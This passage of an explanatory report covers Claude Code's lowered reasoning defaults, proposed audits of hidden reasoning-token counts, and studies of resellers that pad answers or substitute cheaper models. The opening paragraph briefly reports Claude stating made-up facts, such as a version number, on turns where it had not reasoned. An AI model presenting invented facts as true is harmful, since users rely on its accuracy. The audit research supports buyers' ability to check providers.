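Later in the same discussion, Cherny found a problem in five sessions a user had sent him, all at high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended a fixed budget for the time being. The user tried this and still got poor results. Five sessions from one user can't show how common the fault was, but they are the most direct evidence in the episode that Claude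 sometimes thought too little, because Cherny could see how much reasoning each turn had received.

Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Anthropic had declined to answer its specific questions on the record. But in its account of 23 April, Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that the clearing bug had made Claude forgetful and that the length instruction had hurt its coding. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's use of Claude Code. It promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, more gradual releases, and more staff using the same version as the public. Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking as a cause in this account. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev welcomed the account but noted that it came about seven weeks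 after the first problem.

Anthropic also stated that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API was not affected. It did not alter the model itself on 4 March, but it deliberately chose a setting that, in its own tests, made the model slightly less intelligent. Developers who called the API directly were unaffected, but the problems did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Some customers who paid by the token also had the medium default in Claude Code, since the release notes of 7 April record a change from medium to high for API-key users.

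### Whether cost was the motive

A provider saves money when it cuts a subscriber's reasoning, but usually loses money when it cuts the reasoning of a customer who pays per token. If a lower default reduces a subscriber's reasoning from 3 million tokens a month to 2 million, and each million costs $10 to generate, the provider saves $10 a month.

The saving disappears if worse answers lead to enough extra attempts. If the subscriber above has to send 50% more requests, reasoning returns to 3 million tokens, and the provider also has to process more input. Benvanik's post makes this argument with a model that either thinks for 2,000 tokens and succeeds, or thinks for 200 tokens per request and needs ten requests. Both use 2,000 tokens of thinking in total, but the second sends the conversation to the model ten times.

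For agents, that repeated input can cost more than the reasoning. The post values its March usage at $42,121, against $400 in subscription fees. But prosperinai's *Opus 4.6 Dropped. The Benchmarks Are the Least Interesting Part* reports Opus 4.6 prices a third as high as those the post uses, so the value is closer to $14,000. That is still 35 times the fee, though list prices are not Anthropic's costs. Output makes up only about 11% of the total. The true share may be higher, because until early April Claude Code's logs sometimes recorded placeholders instead of final token counts. Even so, a provider worried about the cost of serving this customer would have saved more by reducing the number of turns than by shortening the reasoning.

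Anthropic was short of capacity. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic had also tested removing Claude Code from the $20 Pro plan for about 2% of new sign-ups. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old thinking to save money and that its stated reason, latency, was an excuse.

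No evidence shows that cost was the motive for any of these changes, and some facts suggest it wasn't. Anthropic announced the lower default, let users undo it, and applied it to some customers who paid by the token, which would reduce its revenue from them. It gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default, xhigh, on 16 April, when subscribers using Opus 4.6 were still on medium. The clearing bug probably raised Anthropic's costs, since the server had to process more uncached input.

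An outsider can't tell from the changes alone whether Anthropic made them partly to save money, because generating fewer tokens saves the provider money but also shortens the wait and makes a usage limit last longer. Anthropic gave the shorter wait and longer-lasting limits as its reasons, and they would have been good reasons even if saving money also played a part.

### What subscribers and metered customers stood to lose

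Metered customers and subscribers both got weaker work under the lower default, but metered customers paid less for each request. Subscribers paid the same fee, and their usage limits lasted longer, which helped only those who would otherwise have reached them. The change fits the definition of under-provision for subscribers who had come to expect high effort and missed the announcement, but not for those who saw it and chose to keep medium effort.

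The clearing bug hurt both metered customers and subscribers in two ways. Claude Code withheld earlier reasoning from later turns, even though customers had already been charged for it or had it counted against their usage limits. The bug also increased the amount of uncached input, which added to their charges or usage. At Opus 4.6's input price of $5 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text, a 200,000-token conversation costs $0.10 per turn if all of it is cached and at least $1.00 if none of it is. Metered customers would see the difference on their bills, while subscribers would reach their usage limits sooner.

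Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. This gave anyone still subscribed some compensation, but did not make up for the work they had to redo. In its account, Anthropic did not mention a refund for customers who had paid by the token.

In the analysis, Laurenzo asked Anthropic to report the number of thinking tokens even when it hid the text. Anthropic's API now does this. With that number, users could detect a fall in reasoning without measuring signatures. The count would not have revealed the clearing bug, because Claude Code discarded the reasoning only after the model had generated it.

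## Whether a hidden token count can be audited

A reported count of reasoning tokens helps a buyer only if it is accurate. Researchers have proposed several ways for an outside auditor to check it. Even visible text can be hard to audit, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens.

### One word, two or four tokens

A tokeniser's vocabulary contains whole words, parts of words and single characters, so a word can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. The paper *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (ICML 2026) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

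Recounting the answer with the published tokeniser shows how the text is usually split into tokens. But models sometimes generate the same text with an unusual split, so a mismatch with the reported count does not prove that the provider lied. A provider could also publish a different tokeniser from the one its model uses.

One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability a model assigns to each token in its vocabulary at every step. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A buyer with the probabilities could reject any reported split of the output into tokens that contains a token from outside that set.

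The researchers prove that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the text grows. They start from a problem already known to be hard, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and rewrite it as a problem about tokens.

This protects buyers less than it seems to, because a dishonest provider can overcharge with any longer split, not just the longest. The researchers tried a simple method on 600 prompts from a chatbot website. With a small Llama model, it raised the token count by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. A lower *p* allows fewer tokens at each step, so fewer false splits pass. The tests used a temperature of 1.3, which makes the model choose tokens more randomly than usual. The researchers report that the method works at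 temperatures above 1.0, which suit creative writing, so buyers who use lower temperatures are probably at less risk.

Overcounting a reasoning model's visible tokens adds little to the output charge. In the ship problem from the first section, adding 11.2% to the 326 answer tokens would raise it by only 1.2%. The other 2,624 tokens were hidden, and a provider could inflate that count without having to find a plausible way to split any text into tokens.

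Competition can make false counts more attractive. Suppose an honest company charges $10 per million output tokens for an open model, and a new rival advertises the same model at $9. If the rival overstates its token counts by 11%, it earns about as much per answer as the honest company and attracts buyers who compare list prices. Buyers who compare the cost per task would see that the two companies cost about the same.

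A provider caught overcharging this way would be in breach of its own terms and would damage its reputation. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* argues, however, that sellers in other markets have taken such risks when buyers could not check what they were getting, citing car makers' falsified emissions data. It adds that many smaller companies now host models and have less reputation to lose. This is a good reason to worry about small hosts, but the paper only simulates overcharging and does not report any real provider doing it.

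### Charging by the character

The same researchers prove that charging by the character removes the incentive to report a false split. Suppose a provider charges $40 per million tokens and its text averages one token for every four characters. It could charge $10 per million characters instead and earn the same on average:

| Reported split of "Damascus" | Tokens | Charge by the token | Charge by the character |
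|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | 2 | $0.00008 | $0.00008 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | 4 | $0.00016 | $0.00008 |

Among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport tokens. Single characters are tokens too, so a provider can always report a longer token as its separate characters. If the longer token costs less than its characters, the provider gains by reporting the characters. If it costs more, the provider gains by reporting the longer token when the model really generated the characters. Only equal prices remove both incentives. Different characters can still have different prices, as long as the provider charges for each one every time it appears.

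If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from one answer to the next. In a test with a Llama model and a 20% average margin, 92.4% of answers remained profitable. Most of the loss-making answers had few characters per token, as text in languages other than English often does. Speakers of those languages pay more under token pricing, and charging by the character would partly correct this at the provider's expense.

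Charging by the character works only when the buyer has the text and can count its characters. When the reasoning trace is hidden, the provider has to report the number of characters, and can inflate it as easily as the number of tokens. Charging by the character also does not stop a provider from making visible answers longer, but outsiders can test for that separately.

### A statistical test for visible text

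Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, keep the price per token and look for a pattern of false counts. Their auditor is a trusted third party with access to the model's token probabilities. It sends the provider a prompt and receives an answer with the reported tokens. It then uses the probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would need, on average, to write exactly that text:

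evidence = reported tokens − expected tokens

An honest provider's model sometimes uses more tokens than expected and sometimes fewer, so its evidence averages zero. The auditor combines the evidence from many answers in a score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × evidence)

Here λ sets how much weight each answer gets. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider is cheating. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the score is what mathematicians call a martingale. A gambler who makes fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An audit that flags the provider only when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however long it runs.

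With the Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider added exactly two tokens to every answer and there were no random variation, the score would grow by 14% with each answer and pass 20 at the 23rd. In the simulations, which did include random variation, the audit caught dishonest providers in fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers audited honest providers of three models 150 times each without a false alarm. An auditor can also use old bills, so a provider cannot escape detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

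The test is sensitive, but it requires the text of the reasoning trace. An auditor who hasn't seen the trace cannot estimate how many tokens a model would use to write it.

### CoIn: a commitment to the hidden trace

In Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, short for "Counting the Invisible", the auditor checks the trace without reading most of it. The audit has five steps:

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. It runs each token and each block through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor chooses this model. The numbers for a token and for its block together make up the token's fingerprint.
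2. The provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. It combines the codes in pairs and hashes them again until only one is left. This last code is the root of a hash tree, and the provider gives it to the auditor.
3. When a buyer questions a bill, the buyer picks some blocks and tokens at random. The provider supplies their fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the root. If the result does not match, the fingerprints are not the ones the provider committed to.
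4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. The audit begins with 30% of the blocks. If the scores are too low, it goes on to others, and it flags the bill if it runs out of blocks without a pass. The buyer can then ask the provider to justify the charge by showing the trace.

The hash tree keeps these checks small. To check one of the ship problem's 2,624 reasoning tokens, the auditor would need only 12 neighbouring codes, because a tree that doubles 12 times has room for 4,096 tokens.

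CoIn's average detection rate reached 94.7% for bills with three invented tokens for every genuine one, which would charge the buyer four times the correct amount for reasoning. The rate was 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider has less reason to cheat by a small amount. But 10% of a large provider's reasoning charges is a lot of money, and buyers are least likely to notice a modest overcharge by themselves.

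Audits also pose some risk to honest providers. The network that compares blocks with the answer misclassified about 12% of honest samples, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends that contribute nothing to the answer. The full audit gives a provider more chances to pass, but an honest provider that still fails has to show the buyer text it wanted to keep secret. Even a successful audit reveals some information. With blocks of 256 tokens, the auditor saw the fingerprints of 38% of an honest provider's blocks on average. A language model could use such fingerprints and a few exposed tokens to reconstruct the gist of a block, though not its wording. A company that hides its traces to prevent distillation might object even to revealing the gist.

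### PALACE: a prediction from the prompt and the answer

An auditor could also estimate what the count ought to be. The auditing system PALACE, by Wang and colleagues, needs only the prompt and the answer once its training is complete. For the training, the provider releases a sample of prompts, reasoning traces and answers from its model. The auditor uses them to train a small language model to predict the length of the trace. The training method is GRPO, described earlier as a cause of long reasoning, with a reward for accurate predictions:

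reward = 1 − (size of the error ÷ true length), or zero if this is negative

If the true length is 2,624 tokens and the model predicts 2,000, the reward is 0.76. The auditor trains a separate add-on for each of several subjects, because a medical question and a programming problem with equally long answers can need very different amounts of reasoning. During an audit, a second program identifies the subject and selects the add-on. The auditor flags the provider's count if it is too far from the prediction.

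The tests used traces from DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. At best, PALACE's estimates were within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, 65% of programming problems, 64% of mathematics problems and 60% of medical questions. An auditor who used that margin would therefore wrongly flag more than a third of accurate bills for mathematics problems.

Over many requests, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With one small Qwen model as the predictor, the total was off by 4.8% for general questions and 16.7% for medical questions. But a much simpler network, which used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer, predicted the totals to within 2.3% in every subject. It did badly on individual requests, so it had probably just learned the average length for each set of questions. It could therefore be far off for a buyer whose requests were unusually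 easy or hard. PALACE's total might be more accurate there, but these tests don't show whether it would be.

PALACE's predictions also depend on how long the model's reasoning usually is. If a model regularly reasons for longer than it needs to, the sample traces will be too long, and PALACE will learn to predict token counts that include the waste.

### Evidence from the company under audit

In 2026, Hoque and colleagues tested CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three. The audits fail for a common reason, which is that the company under audit supplies the evidence:

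| Audit | What the provider supplies | What the audit leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The trace behind the fingerprints | That the model generated this trace for this request |
| PALACE | The answer and the training sample | How many tokens the model really used |
| Statistical test | The reported tokens | That each individual bill is correct |

In each case, the auditor measures something that usually accompanies an honest count, and the provider can influence that measurement. CoIn's hash tree, for example, stops a provider from changing the trace after committing to it, but cannot show where the trace came from.

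Auditors can choose some of their tests only after the provider has committed to its evidence, or train a predictor on data from elsewhere. Hoque and colleagues found that such measures make an audit harder to evade but do not guarantee a correct bill. They examined only three audits, so their results do not show that a reliable audit is impossible. They accept that existing audits can still discourage overcharging. Their analysis excludes overthinking, which no audit of a token count can detect.

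Some researchers conclude that a reliable audit has to tie the token count to the computation that produced the answer. Trusted hardware, cryptographic proof or a third party rerunning the computation could each do this.

### Why a meter is not enough

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It runs a program that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter, and it signs a statement of which program ran. A provider could use one as a token meter that counts tokens as it turns them into text and signs a receipt for the total. For visible text, this would settle the "Damascus" problem, because the buyer has the text and the receipt gives the number of tokens the provider turned into it.

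With hidden reasoning, the meter would count tokens correctly but could not verify where they came from. As Hoque and colleagues explain, a provider could pass it a trace that the model never generated for the request and still get a valid receipt. The buyer would have no text to compare with the receipt. To rule this out, the enclave has to run the model itself or check a proof that the model ran.

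Estimates of the overhead of running a whole model in an enclave differ widely. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite about 20% for Nvidia's H100 chip. Sun and colleagues, in their position paper on hidden charges, put the loss of speed at under 3% but give no source. Even the higher figure might be affordable. If generating a million tokens costs the provider $10, as in the first section's invented example, a 20% overhead adds $2 to the cost of tokens it sells for $40.

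Equipment may be a bigger obstacle than running costs. According to Guo and colleagues, only certain Nvidia chips can act as enclaves for this work, so companies that use Google's or Amazon's AI chips would have to redesign much of their infrastructure. Buyers would also have to trust the chip maker and the enclave's security.

### Proof for a random sample

A cryptographic proof of computation lets a provider show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a hash of the model, so it cannot switch models later. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Existing systems also limit the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern AI chips. Guo and colleagues consider these systems impractical for real services.

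Their own system, IMMACULATE, saves money by checking very few requests. It relies on the assumption that overcharging is profitable only if a provider does it often. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, waits for the answers, then reveals itself and demands proof. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects only 1% of those. Each check then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the provider cheated on only 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks. These numbers do not depend on how many customers the provider has.

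Even an honest provider doesn't get exactly the same results twice, because AI chips round their calculations and can do them in a different order. IMMACULATE therefore measures how far the provider's results are from those of a more precise run. When the researchers ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters honestly, the difference was large at 0.017% of steps. This rose to 1.7% when they ran the model at lower precision, which saves money, and to 11% when they substituted a much smaller model.

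To allow for some false alarms, they would accept up to three failed checks out of 3,000 a day. On the assumptions above, a cheating provider would exceed this limit on about a third of days, giving it roughly a 95% chance of being caught within a week.

Guo and colleagues argue that over-reporting tokens amounts to adding false steps to the model's computation, so a check that can detect a substitute model should detect it too. This is plausible, since the proof has to connect the reported token count to the steps the model took. But they tested the system only on providers that used the wrong model or precision, so their detection rates do not measure how well it would catch an inflated bill.

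The provider's routine overhead is small. It has to store about one kilobyte of data per token, or 3 megabytes for the output of the ship problem, and delete it later if nobody asks for an audit. This slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each check, however, took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. The researchers ran their checks in an enclave on an ordinary processor, so these figures do not cover a purely cryptographic proof, which would have a higher overhead.

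At 3,000 checks a day, the audit would take as much machine time as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million requests, though on cheaper machines. That is less than 0.3% of the machine time a company uses to serve a billion requests a day, but a host that serves a million would spend more machine time on audits than on its customers, and small hosts have the least reputation to lose.

### Signed receipts for every call

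An AI agent can make dozens of calls to a model for one task, often through a broker that chooses which provider to use. A broker could charge twice for the same call, or route it to a cheaper model. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system that follows each call from the user's instruction to the final bill.

The user first signs a statement listing the models the agent may use and its spending limit. Each time one party passes a call to another, both sign a record of it. The provider then issues a receipt showing the charge and the token counts, including reasoning tokens. The auditor matches receipts to calls one to one and recalculates the bill. Because both parties keep a copy of each record, either can expose a call that the bill leaves out.

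To show that a count is right, the provider has to back its receipt with an enclave or a cryptographic proof that links the count to the model's work on that request. The auditor also checks that the model received the input the parties agreed on. A provider that secretly added an instruction to think for longer should fail this check, unless its registered rules for preparing the input allowed the change. TokenProv could therefore catch this form of padding as well as over-reporting, but it would not catch a provider that had trained its model to be long-winded.

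With signed receipts, the system ran five models at 94.4% to 107.4% of their normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. The figures above 100% presumably reflect ordinary variation in speed. These results are encouraging, but a signature proves only that the provider issued the count and that it hasn't been changed since. Making the count itself trustworthy requires an enclave or proof, which adds further overhead.

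A provider can put off producing proofs until somebody asks for them. In a test with eight calls, this reduced the delay for the user from 1.20 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds, using proofs that covered only part of the computation. The average cost then depends on how often the auditor asks:

average proving time per request = share of requests audited × time per proof

If a proof takes ten minutes (a hypothetical figure) and the auditor picks one request in 1,000, proofs add an average of 0.6 seconds per request. A proof for a large commercial model might take much longer.

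### Re-execution by a third party

A third party with access to both the model and the original trace could audit the token count by feeding each token back to the model and checking whether the model could have generated it. Running the prompt again would prove little, because runs of the same prompt differ so much in length.

Checking a trace this way is much cheaper than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Guo and colleagues mention TopLoc, a system that uses this shortcut for public models. Roughly estimated from o4-mini's input price, processing all 3,080 tokens of the ship problem would cost about a third of a cent, or a quarter of the original bill. Checking one request in 100 would then add about 0.3% to the total cost.

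For open models, this is probably the most practical of the stronger checks, if the host hands over the trace. For closed models, the third party would need the model itself, which is among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Developers have shared raw traces with METR for safety research, but handing over a model would be a much bigger step. The third party might have to work inside the provider's own data centre, and would then need some assurance that it was using the same model that had served the customer.

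Even in principle, re-execution can show only that the model could have written a trace, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model wrote it in answer to the request. It would help if the provider committed to the trace when it answered, because it could not then prepare a different one for the audit.

### Who could demand an audit

Every audit that covers hidden reasoning needs something from the provider, such as a hash tree, a sample of traces, a commitment to a model or a signed receipt. The research on these audits identifies no law, regulator or standard contract that entitles buyers to demand it. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that there were no technical or legal standards for billing hidden reasoning, so users had to trust the provider.

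The closest legal power this research cites is Article 74(13) of the European Union's AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of a high-risk AI system if testing and the provider's own documents have proved insufficient. Artola Velasco and colleagues treat it as a sign that regulators could give auditors access to commercial models. But the power belongs to public authorities and covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Source code would also not show how many tokens a model used for a particular customer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* notes that the Act mainly addresses risks to safety and fundamental rights rather than the accuracy of bills.

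A provider that charged for tokens its model never generated would presumably still be breaking its contract, but the buyer would have difficulty proving it. In many countries, government inspectors test petrol pumps and electricity meters because customers cannot easily do so themselves. A similar inspection of token counts would need an agreed method and an inspector with access to the provider's systems, but it would not need a new theory of fraud.

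Until then, an audit can happen only if the provider volunteers for it. An honest provider might do so to attract customers who worry about their bills. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider could run CoIn on its own service while keeping its traces secret. Large customers are in the best position to ask for an audit, because they can make it a condition of the contract.

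## An outside test of fifteen commercial services

Some audits of hidden token counts work only if the provider cooperates. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for padding that needs only an ordinary customer account. They ran it on 15 services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models, and seven behaved as a padded service would. The test was built for visible answers, so it can't show whether anyone pads hidden reasoning.

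### How the test works

A normal service answers a multiple-choice question briefly, and its answer gets much longer if the customer asks it to set out its reasoning step by step. If a service already pushes its model to write at length, the same request adds little. The researchers therefore send each question twice, once alone and once with a request for the steps, and compare the lengths:

relative gain = (length with the request − length without it) ÷ (length without it + 1)

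A question scores 1 if the answer grows by 60% or less, and 2 if it doesn't grow at all. With invented lengths:

| | Question alone | With the request for steps | Relative gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 857% | 0 |
| Padded service, answer grows slightly | 300 tokens | 330 tokens | 10% | 1 |
| Padded service, answer doesn't grow | 300 tokens | 290 tokens | None | 2 |

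The researchers ask 20 questions, add up the three highest scores, and flag the service if the total is 3 or more. They use only the highest scores because a dishonest provider might pad only some requests.

The test works because padding makes a model less likely to end its answer after each token. Chen and colleagues found that padding lowers this chance sharply, while further pressure to write more hardly changes it. If the chance fell from 5% to 0.5%, the average answer would grow from 20 tokens to 200. A further fall to 0.4% would add only 50 tokens.

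A provider that recognised the request for steps could stop padding that answer, but the answer would then grow even less and the score would rise. To avoid detection, the provider would have to leave the answer to the plain question unpadded, and that question looks like any other customer's.

### Tests on models the researchers controlled

Chen and colleagues first padded the answers of four open models in five ways. Every method made each model's average answer at least ten times as long, while accuracy fell by about two points on average. The unpadded answers averaged only 4 to 28 tokens, so customers with longer tasks might see a smaller proportional increase.

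The paper's average detection rate of 85.1% is the area under a curve. To plot it, the researchers varied the share of padded requests from none to all and recorded how often the test raised an alarm at each level. The average therefore includes cases that are almost impossible to detect, such as a provider that pads one request in 20, and should not be read as the share of padded services that the test caught. The rate rose to 94.4% with 50 questions instead of 20. For one combination of model and padding method, it was only 63%.

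The false-alarm rate averaged 0.02% when the models had no standing instructions and 1.83% when the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." With one of the four models, that harmless sentence raised the rate to 7.3%.

### The seven flagged services

All 15 services are third-party resellers, whose names the researchers withhold. They made 40 calls to each.

| Model advertised | Services tested | Services flagged | Scores |
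|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even at the highest false-alarm rate in the earlier tests, the test would flag only about one of 15 honest services. Either some of these services lengthen their answers, or the earlier false-alarm rates don't apply to the models they sell.

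The rates probably don't carry over. Chen and colleagues chose the 60% threshold using models that normally answered in a few words, but a newer GPT model may explain its answer without being asked. If its normal answer takes 150 tokens and its answer with steps takes 220, the increase is about 47%, which is below the threshold, so the question scores 1 even without any padding. Three such questions out of 20 are enough to flag the service.

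Hidden reasoning could have the same effect. The researchers assume the buyer can see every token billed as output, but GPT-5 models can produce hidden reasoning before answering. If a service includes that reasoning in its output count, a few more lines in the visible answer make little difference to the total.

All seven flagged services advertise a GPT-5 model, which fits both explanations. If the flags had fallen at random, the chance that none of the four GPT-4o mini services would be flagged was only about 5%. A control test on OpenAI's own API would have helped decide between the explanations, but the paper reports none.

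The model can't fully explain the scores, because services that advertised the same model scored differently. One Luna service scored 3 and the other 0. But six of the seven flagged services scored 3 out of 6, so they might not have been flagged if one or two questions had gone differently.

Even a service that does lengthen its answers may not be doing so to raise the bill. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed intervention that increases billed output, whatever its purpose. A reseller that tells the model to be thorough would qualify, even if it wanted better answers. They state that a flag does not prove intent or misconduct, and advise researchers to repeat the test and find other evidence before publicly accusing a provider. Their result justifies testing these resellers again, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many pad their answers.

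### Wrong models and wrong charges

Other studies of resellers give stronger evidence that some customers don't get what they pay for. A reseller, also called a gateway or relay, passes a customer's request to a model and bills the customer itself. Researchers can therefore send the same request directly to the model's developer and compare the results.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, ran the same 25-turn conversation through ten resellers. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. The resellers' own token counts implied the lower charge, so over-reported tokens do not explain the difference. A buyer could detect the overcharge by multiplying the reported token counts by the published prices.

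That check would miss answers that are too long. One of the eight resellers that charged correctly reported about 365,000 output tokens for a conversation that used 201,000 on OpenAI's API. Padding, a different model or a false count could each explain the gap.

Lin and colleagues also trained a program to recognise models from features of their answers, such as whether they were correct and how many steps they contained. It identified 97% of the answers from GPT-5 on OpenAI's API as GPT-5, but only 13% of the answers one reseller sold as GPT-5. That reseller charged correctly for GPT-4o, while the reseller that overcharged by 62.8% mostly seemed to supply the models it advertised. Buyers therefore need to check the model and the bill separately.

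In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that sell access to models in countries where the developers restrict it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like those of a different model. Two resellers appeared to answer GPT-5 requests with GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two also appeared to replace DeepSeek's reasoning model with its non-reasoning one, which would be a severe form of under-provision.

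In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers looked like those of a newer or larger model than the one advertised. The identification method was right 96% of the time on services the researchers had set up themselves, so its errors probably don't explain most of the mismatches.

A reseller may also supply the right model but less of its reasoning. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower than Google's on competition mathematics, although its answers otherwise looked like those of the right model. A smaller thinking budget or cut-off answers could have led to the drop, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

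### Extra input tokens on newer models

The same problems appear with recent models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and flagged nine whose answers differed in accuracy from the official API's. Seven of the nine were among the ten resellers that charged less than the developers, and two were among the ten that charged the same or more. This suggests that cheaper resellers are riskier, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random.

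In a second round 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine services still had a flag and two others had gained one. One of the two newly flagged services charged the official price. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, its version of Astra sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. An older model handling some of the requests could explain this.

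Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. For one question, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens and two of the resellers counted 4,416. Most of the extra tokens were cached, which made them cheaper. The resellers may have added their own long instructions to every request, or they may have made up the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues could check account balances at only one of these five resellers, and it did charge the customer for the extra tokens. This is the clearest evidence so far of a customer paying for unexplained tokens, but the extra tokens were input tokens, not reasoning tokens.

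A reseller that passes such tests may still be substituting models. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced some of Astra's answers with answers from OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged the mixture 78% of the time when Luna supplied half the answers, but only 4% when it supplied a quarter.

None of these studies establishes why a reseller delivered the wrong model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misrepresentation, misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes. The customer loses out in all three cases, but only misrepresentation is fraud.

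### Different hosts of the same open model

Open models allow a more direct comparison, because several companies can host the same one. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model under a licence that lets anyone run it commercially. DeepSeek itself charges $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak hours, so the bill for the same number of tokens can double even when the host and model stay the same.

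The same model can also use more tokens on one host than on another. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared three hosts for each of two open models, DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash and Z.AI's GLM 5.2. Two of the GLM hosts served quantised (lower-precision) versions, which used 6% more tokens per problem. Those hosts would have to charge about 5.7% less per token to match the original's cost per problem. Some answers also ran until they reached the token limit, and the customer paid for all of those tokens without getting a usable result.

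The hosts of V4 Flash were much more consistent, probably because DeepSeek had trained the model to run at low precision. A host whose version of V4 Flash regularly produced much longer reasoning than the others would therefore be worth investigating. With GLM 5.2, a difference of a few per cent would more likely be due to quantisation than to padding.

### Evidence against the large developers

No comparable evidence has emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has billed customers for reasoning tokens its models never generated, or has padded reasoning to raise bills. In June 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* reported an estimate of overcharges to companies that use AI models, which it attributed to errors, not falsified token counts.

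Subscribers are also suing Anthropic, claiming that its Max 5x and 20x plans provide far less than five and 20 times the usage of its cheaper plans, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. Anthropic argues that the subscribers ignore what its promises state, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

In November a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it proceed, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). The judge did not decide whether Anthropic misled anyone. The dispute is about how much usage a flat fee buys, so it is closer to under-provision than to false billing.

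The lack of evidence against the large developers is only mildly reassuring. Lin and colleagues found no discrepancy in OpenAI's own charges for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o does not produce a hidden reasoning trace. Guo and colleagues point out that a false count of hidden tokens leaves no sign in the answer. Researchers can catch a reseller by comparing it with the official API, but they have no similar reference for the official API itself.

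## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written as tokens

In the cases so far, a model's reasoning existed as text even when the buyer could not see it. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's next model would reveal less of its thinking because of a new technique called recurrent depth. This technique lets a model do more computation before each token without recording it as text.

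### How recurrent depth works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. After the last layer, the model picks the next token.

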